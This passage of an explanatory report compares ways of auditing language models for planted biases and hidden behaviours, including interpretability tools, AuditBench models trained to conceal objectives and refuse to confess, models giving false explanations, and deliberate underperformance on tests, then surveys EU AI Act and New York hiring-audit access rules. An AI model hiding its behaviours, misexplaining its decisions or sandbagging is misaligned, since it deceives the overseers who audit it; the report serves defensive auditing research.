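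- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features with short descriptions, such as a medical topic, and lists the most active ones.

At the end of each audit, the agent described the bias in its own words, and another language model compared that description with the true bias and scored it from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues audited each of the 163 models three times in each condition and averaged the scores.

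### Internal access helped with race and hurt with age

With outputs alone, the agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias, probably because the race bias often appeared in the models' written reasoning. When the models gave a biased answer, their reasoning explicitly used the patient's race 79 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for gender and 9 per cent for age. Across the models, this rate correlated with the audit score at 0.79.

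All three internal tools raised the auditor's average score on the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. Internal access hindered the auditor on the age bias, where it most needed help, and steering lowered its average score there by 0.21 points.

The comparison may also understate what output testing can find. When the agent could see only the model's outputs, it used an average of just 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might have found more.

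Two of the audits show how a tool can help or mislead. In the first, a model with the race bias chose the lowest starting dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and suggested that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. With outputs alone, the agent described only unsound or dangerous departures from standard care, and its average score was 3.44. The Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". With this readout, the agent identified underdosing, and its average score rose to 4.44. But the written answer already contained the low dose and the reference to the patient's origin, so the lens drew attention to evidence that a more careful reader could have found without it.

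The other model had the age bias. The agent scored 3.11 with outputs alone, noticing that the model chose the most aggressive treatment. In one case, the patient was taking valproic acid, but the steered answer wrongly referred to lithium. The agent suspected that the model tended to link bipolar disorder with lithium and, in one audit, used its whole budget to test that idea. It never tested whether the patient's age mattered, and its score fell to 1.00 in all three audits.

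An ordinary paired test could have confirmed the age bias if the agent had thought of it and been allowed enough questions. Suppose making the patient young changes the answer towards aggressive treatment in 35 per cent of cases and away from it in 5 per cent. By the formula for paired tests, detecting this takes about 33 pairs, or 66 questions, far more than the agent was allowed. The experiment therefore tests how well an auditor can guess an unknown bias from a few answers, and is weaker evidence about audits that test for a named bias on a large scale.

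### Results from other planted models

In *AuditBench*, a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An auditing agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
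|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus honesty steering | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts for the three most successful methods. None of them uses activations, but they require control over the exact text the model receives, which a commercial chat service may not allow. An inspector with only an ordinary chat window would be closer to the 35.5 per cent.

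Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did badly here for much the same reason as in the clinical audit. It often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

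Three of four teams of human auditors also found a model's hidden objective in a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, as described by Sheshadri and colleagues. In a later experiment by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These results suggest that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

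*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the value of internal tools depends on how honestly a model explains itself. The researchers trained 720 small models to use hidden rules to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price, age and brand. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the agent's accuracy.

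| The model's explanations | Decisions only | Decisions and explanations | Decisions and relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| No training to explain | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching is an internal method that estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision. It helped in every row, but when the model explained itself correctly, asking the model worked slightly better. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which details were present in the input, not which ones the model used. Probing classifiers have the same weakness.

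This may explain a conflict between the two studies. Internal access was most useful in *Pando* when the model gave no honest explanation, but least useful in the clinical audit for the age bias, which the models rarely mentioned. Wang and colleagues did not try relevance patching or any other method that traces a decision back to the input. Using one on the age-biased models would be a fairer test of internal access.

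### Why the training recipe changes the verdict

The training method used to plant a bias can also shift a model's activations on unrelated text, alter its writing style or damage its general abilities. Two models may therefore give the biased answer equally often but differ in how easily a tool exposes the bias.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. They trained models in several ways and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, it helped an investigator identify the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, 16.3 per cent in models that had learned the habit from another model's answers, and 10.8 per cent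 in models where the researchers had worked the habit into an ordinary stage of preference training. A test using only one of these training methods could make the tool look useful or nearly useless, depending on the method.

Damage to a model can distort the comparison in either direction. Some of the *Pando* models had learned to output only "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when asked for one. This makes output testing look weaker than it would be on a normal assistant. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which preserved more of their general ability. In one of them, an agent's accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56 to 76 per cent, although the hidden rule was the same.

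Among the clinical models, the Jacobian lens tended to reveal more relevant words in race-biased models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer in gender-biased models with better chat ability (a correlation of −0.40). These correlations do not establish cause, but they are a reason to test each tool on several kinds of model.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow training can also make internal tools look too good. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens:

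δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

δ revealed the subject of the special training even though the text was unrelated to it. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes made the model respond to a request for a joke with text about baking. An agent given this information and allowed five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

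Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by shifting towards cakes all the time. When they removed this shift, the models did worse on the special training data, and two of the three they checked did better on ordinary text. Training for a whole professional domain left a weaker trace than narrow training, and broad chat training left little or none. The 91 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical assistant.

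They recommend mixing in unrelated text to weaken the trace, but this is not a reliable fix. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing made the habit harder for the activation oracle to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The trace probably does not explain the clinical audit's result for the race bias, because even without mixing, at most about 1 per cent of the words that Wang and colleagues read from such differences were related to the planted bias.

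### False alarms

All 163 models in the clinical audit were biased, so its scores cannot show how often the agent would report a bias in an unbiased model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) suggests that such false reports are a real risk. Its auditing agent reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about a quarter of sessions, although the researchers had planted only a preference for owls or for Fanta. Repeating an audit until it finds something would make false reports more likely, so the paper counts how often independent sessions find the same bias.

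### Inherited biases may be harder to find

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers added the behaviours late, mostly by short fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Models acquire many stereotypes early in pretraining, from scattered examples among trillions of words. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier to be harder to detect, because they are more entangled with everything else the model has learned. They have not tested this, and it may not hold for every bias. Ahsan and colleagues found that one general assistant used much the same internal feature for gender in medicine as elsewhere. An auditor might find a feature quite easily when the model uses it so widely.

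Methods that compare a model with its original can detect a planted bias but would miss one inherited unchanged. The planted biases are also unusually strong. The clinical models had to give the biased answer at least 30 percentage points more often for the chosen group, while the average gap for Llama in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues was 12 points. Both output tests and internal tools may do worse on biases of a realistic size.

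### The missing experiment

A better test would plant a bias in pretraining, adapt the model and then ask auditors to find it. Researchers could invent a town and add stories about it to the pretraining text, in which residents rarely repay their debts. They would pretrain a second model on the same text, except that the town's residents repay as often as anyone else. Both models would then go through the same post-training and be trained to assess loan applications, using data that never mentions the town. Under the causal definition, the inherited bias would be the difference in how the two models treat the town's residents.

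To test whether auditors can also trace the source, the researchers would add the bias to some of the loan data as well.

| Bias in the pretraining text | Bias in the loan data | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No bias |
| No | Yes | A bias added during adaptation |
| Yes | No | An inherited bias, if it survived |
| Yes | Yes | A bias with both sources |

The researchers would need to use paired tests to confirm which biases survived, and adjust the training so that inherited and added biases were about equally strong. Otherwise, auditors might find one kind more often only because it was stronger. Some auditors would get only the outputs, others the weights, and others the training data as well. All would have the same time and computing budget.

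Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent would take about 94 independent audits for each kind of access. Repeated audits of one model are not independent, so the researchers would need many pretrained models or several different planted biases in each. Using models with about a billion weights would keep the cost down. A bias about an invented town is easier to find than a real stereotype, which is linked to many other words and ideas. Some of the models should therefore have a stronger version of a bias that ordinary text already contains.

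## What access the law gives inspectors

The researchers in those experiments chose how much each auditor could see. For a product on the market, access depends on the law and on what the supplier agrees to. The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities access to data, documents and sometimes the model itself, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, requires only an audit of outcomes.

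Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system. A recruitment firm that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model is the provider of the tool. The company that supplied the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and has separate duties.

### Which European rules apply now

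The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, the first of which were due to apply on 2 August.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
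| Duties of general-purpose model suppliers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to evaluate those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus does not specify whether fine-tuning a tool again, or replacing its pretrained model, counts as a significant change.

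### The adapter's duty to examine its data

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

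The article does not distinguish pretraining data from adaptation data. The recruitment firm would have to examine trillions of words it has never seen on a broad reading, but only the past decisions it used for fine-tuning on a narrow one. The narrow reading is more practical, but the duty would then not cover the source of an inherited bias. The firm must still identify gaps in its data that prevent compliance, and those gaps are where a pretrained model's bias is most likely to remain.

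For systems developed without training a model, the duty covers only the testing data. A firm that adapts a model by prompting might claim this exception because it trained nothing itself. An authority could reply that the system still depends on a trained model.

*Article 25*, also in the Commission's amended text, is meant to give the adapter the information it lacks. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even if anyone can download the model.

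The rule does not list training data among the things a supplier must share. It also works less well when several companies adapt a model in turn, because the last supplier may never have had the pretraining data. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act suggest.

A company that turns an ordinary AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the new system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers may not put its system to high-risk use.

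### What national authorities can see

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, have the broadest access to development records. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used for a high-risk system, remotely where appropriate. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

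These powers formally began in August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities probably can't use them before then.

The provider must hand over the data, but a provider that adapted someone else's model can supply only the data it has. An authority inspecting the recruitment firm would therefore receive the past hiring decisions but not the pretraining data. The technical documentation must at least describe any pretrained system the firm used and how the firm modified it, so the authority should not need a provenance test to identify the parent model.

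If the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must respond within 30 days with any information it considers relevant. When one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises the system as well. Exceptions include medical devices and many banking systems.

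Article 74 does not mention weights, and a provider could argue that "source code" does not include them. The Commission's rules for evaluating general-purpose models list source code and weights separately. For systems that need an outside assessment before sale, such as many medical devices, the Act lets the assessor examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, again only as a last resort. Providers of hiring tools normally assess their own systems.

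Equality bodies can request documents through the market surveillance authority and, if the documents are insufficient, ask it to organise tests. Rejected applicants and independent researchers have neither power, but they can complain to the authority.

### The public summary of training data

Anyone can read the summary of training content that Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Suppliers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

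Suppliers filling in the template give the size of their training data only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so one model in the middle range could have been trained on nearly 10,000 times as much text as another. Suppliers must name large public datasets but can describe many private ones in general terms. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

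An inspector could learn from a list of training sources that a model was trained on a particular forum, or that another company's model generated some of its synthetic data. That may suggest which biases to test for. But the list does not show how often "lazy" appears near the name of a nationality, the kind of count that predicted stereotypes in OLMo 2. It also does not show which groups the text describes or what the supplier's filters removed.

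Suppliers must also prepare two more detailed, non-public documents. The one for authorities covers the origin and selection of the data and, where applicable, methods for detecting bias. The one for companies that build on the model covers the type and origin of the data and how the supplier curated it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from preparing both documents unless the model poses "systemic risk". They must still publish the public summary. Anyone who downloads a small open model to adapt it may therefore get nothing more detailed than a list of sources.

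### What the Commission can demand from a model supplier

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly or through independent experts appointed by the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies how much access the Commission can require. This may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. The supplier may have to provide every level of access its own employees have, and the Commission can require the supplier to turn off any logging that would record the tests.

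This is enough for probing, steering and activation patching. The list does not mention training data, though the clause about employees might cover it. But the regulation concerns access to the model, and a supplier could object that its training data are not part of the model. The Commission can also demand information under Article 91, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that suppliers face fines for incomplete or misleading replies.

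The AI Office can evaluate a model only to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. A general-purpose supplier's basic duties cover documentation, copyright and the public summary, but do not require the model to be unbiased. To evaluate a model for bias, the Office would therefore probably have to treat bias as a systemic risk, which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious harm to fundamental rights across the EU.

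The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, far below the limit. Many medical and hiring tools could be built on models of that size, and the AI Office would have little basis for examining those models for bias unless it designated them as systemic risks.

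### When an adapter answers for the model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Few adapters will reach this threshold. K2-Horizon's pretraining and mid-training used about 17 trillion tokens, so an adapter retraining all its weights would need roughly 5.7 trillion more to reach it, even ignoring post-training. The Indic model's continued pretraining used 1.27 trillion. At a generous 1,000 tokens per case, the triage data of Aljohani and colleagues would total about 100 million tokens.

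If the adapter neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. A model with 7 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 0.8 trillion tokens of training. The Indic run would exceed it, although it would be far below a third of a 15-trillion-token pretraining. An adapter can therefore become responsible for a model, when it otherwise would not be, because the supplier did not disclose the compute.

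Even then, the adapter has to document only its modification, and its public summary covers only the data it added. The original supplier remains responsible for describing the pretraining data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the adapter must also assess and reduce the modified model's systemic risks.

In one case, an adapter may have to provide a summary of training content that it neither chose nor saw. This can happen when a supplier outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model there, but the adapter builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway. The guidelines then treat the adapter as the model's provider, which makes it responsible for the summary.

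### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare error rates by race, an auditor needs to know people's race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. It treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, but not gender or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, has extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. A supplier can therefore use such data to test its pretrained model for bias, and a hospital can use it to test a system it bought.

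A firm may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would therefore have to consider paired tests with invented applicants first. It must also secure the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The condition that no other party may receive or access the data makes independent audits difficult. An outside auditor might have to write the test, let the firm run it, and see only the totals. This protects the people whose data is used, but the auditor has to trust the firm to run the test honestly.

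### New York's audit of outcomes

Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

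selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ applicants from that group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 168 of 800 women, the selection rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, but an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 still meets the audit requirement once it publishes the result.

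The ratio can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified. If a tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified men, 60 per cent of the qualified women and nobody else, it selects 240 men and 240 women. The impact ratio is 1, although the tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

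*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study separate from the official reviews, found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

### Who could carry out each audit

Local Law 144 sets minimum requirements for an audit, so auditors may also run paired tests or study a model's activations if the employer and vendor agree. The law gives them no right to demand weights or training data. The AI Act gives authorities much more access, but divides it among them.

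| Audit | Who could do it under the AI Act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | The provider, the deployer or a national authority | Outsiders may not be able to use the system |
| Error rates by race | The provider or deployer | Outside auditors cannot see the sensitive data |
| Examining the adaptation data | The provider, or a national authority from December 2027 | Older systems may be exempt |
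| Comparing the tool with its pretrained model | The provider or a national authority | A closed model may require help from the AI Office |
| Probing or steering a general-purpose model | The AI Office and its experts | The bias must fall within the grounds for an evaluation |
| Searching the pretraining data | The supplier | No outsider has a clear right to the full data |

Open weights remove some of these obstacles because anyone can probe or steer a model they have downloaded. The recruitment firm could also adapt a second pretrained model on its own records to measure how much of a bias was inherited. A national authority that obtained those records could try this too, if it can show that the experiment is necessary for its work. Neither law explicitly requires anyone to run such an experiment.
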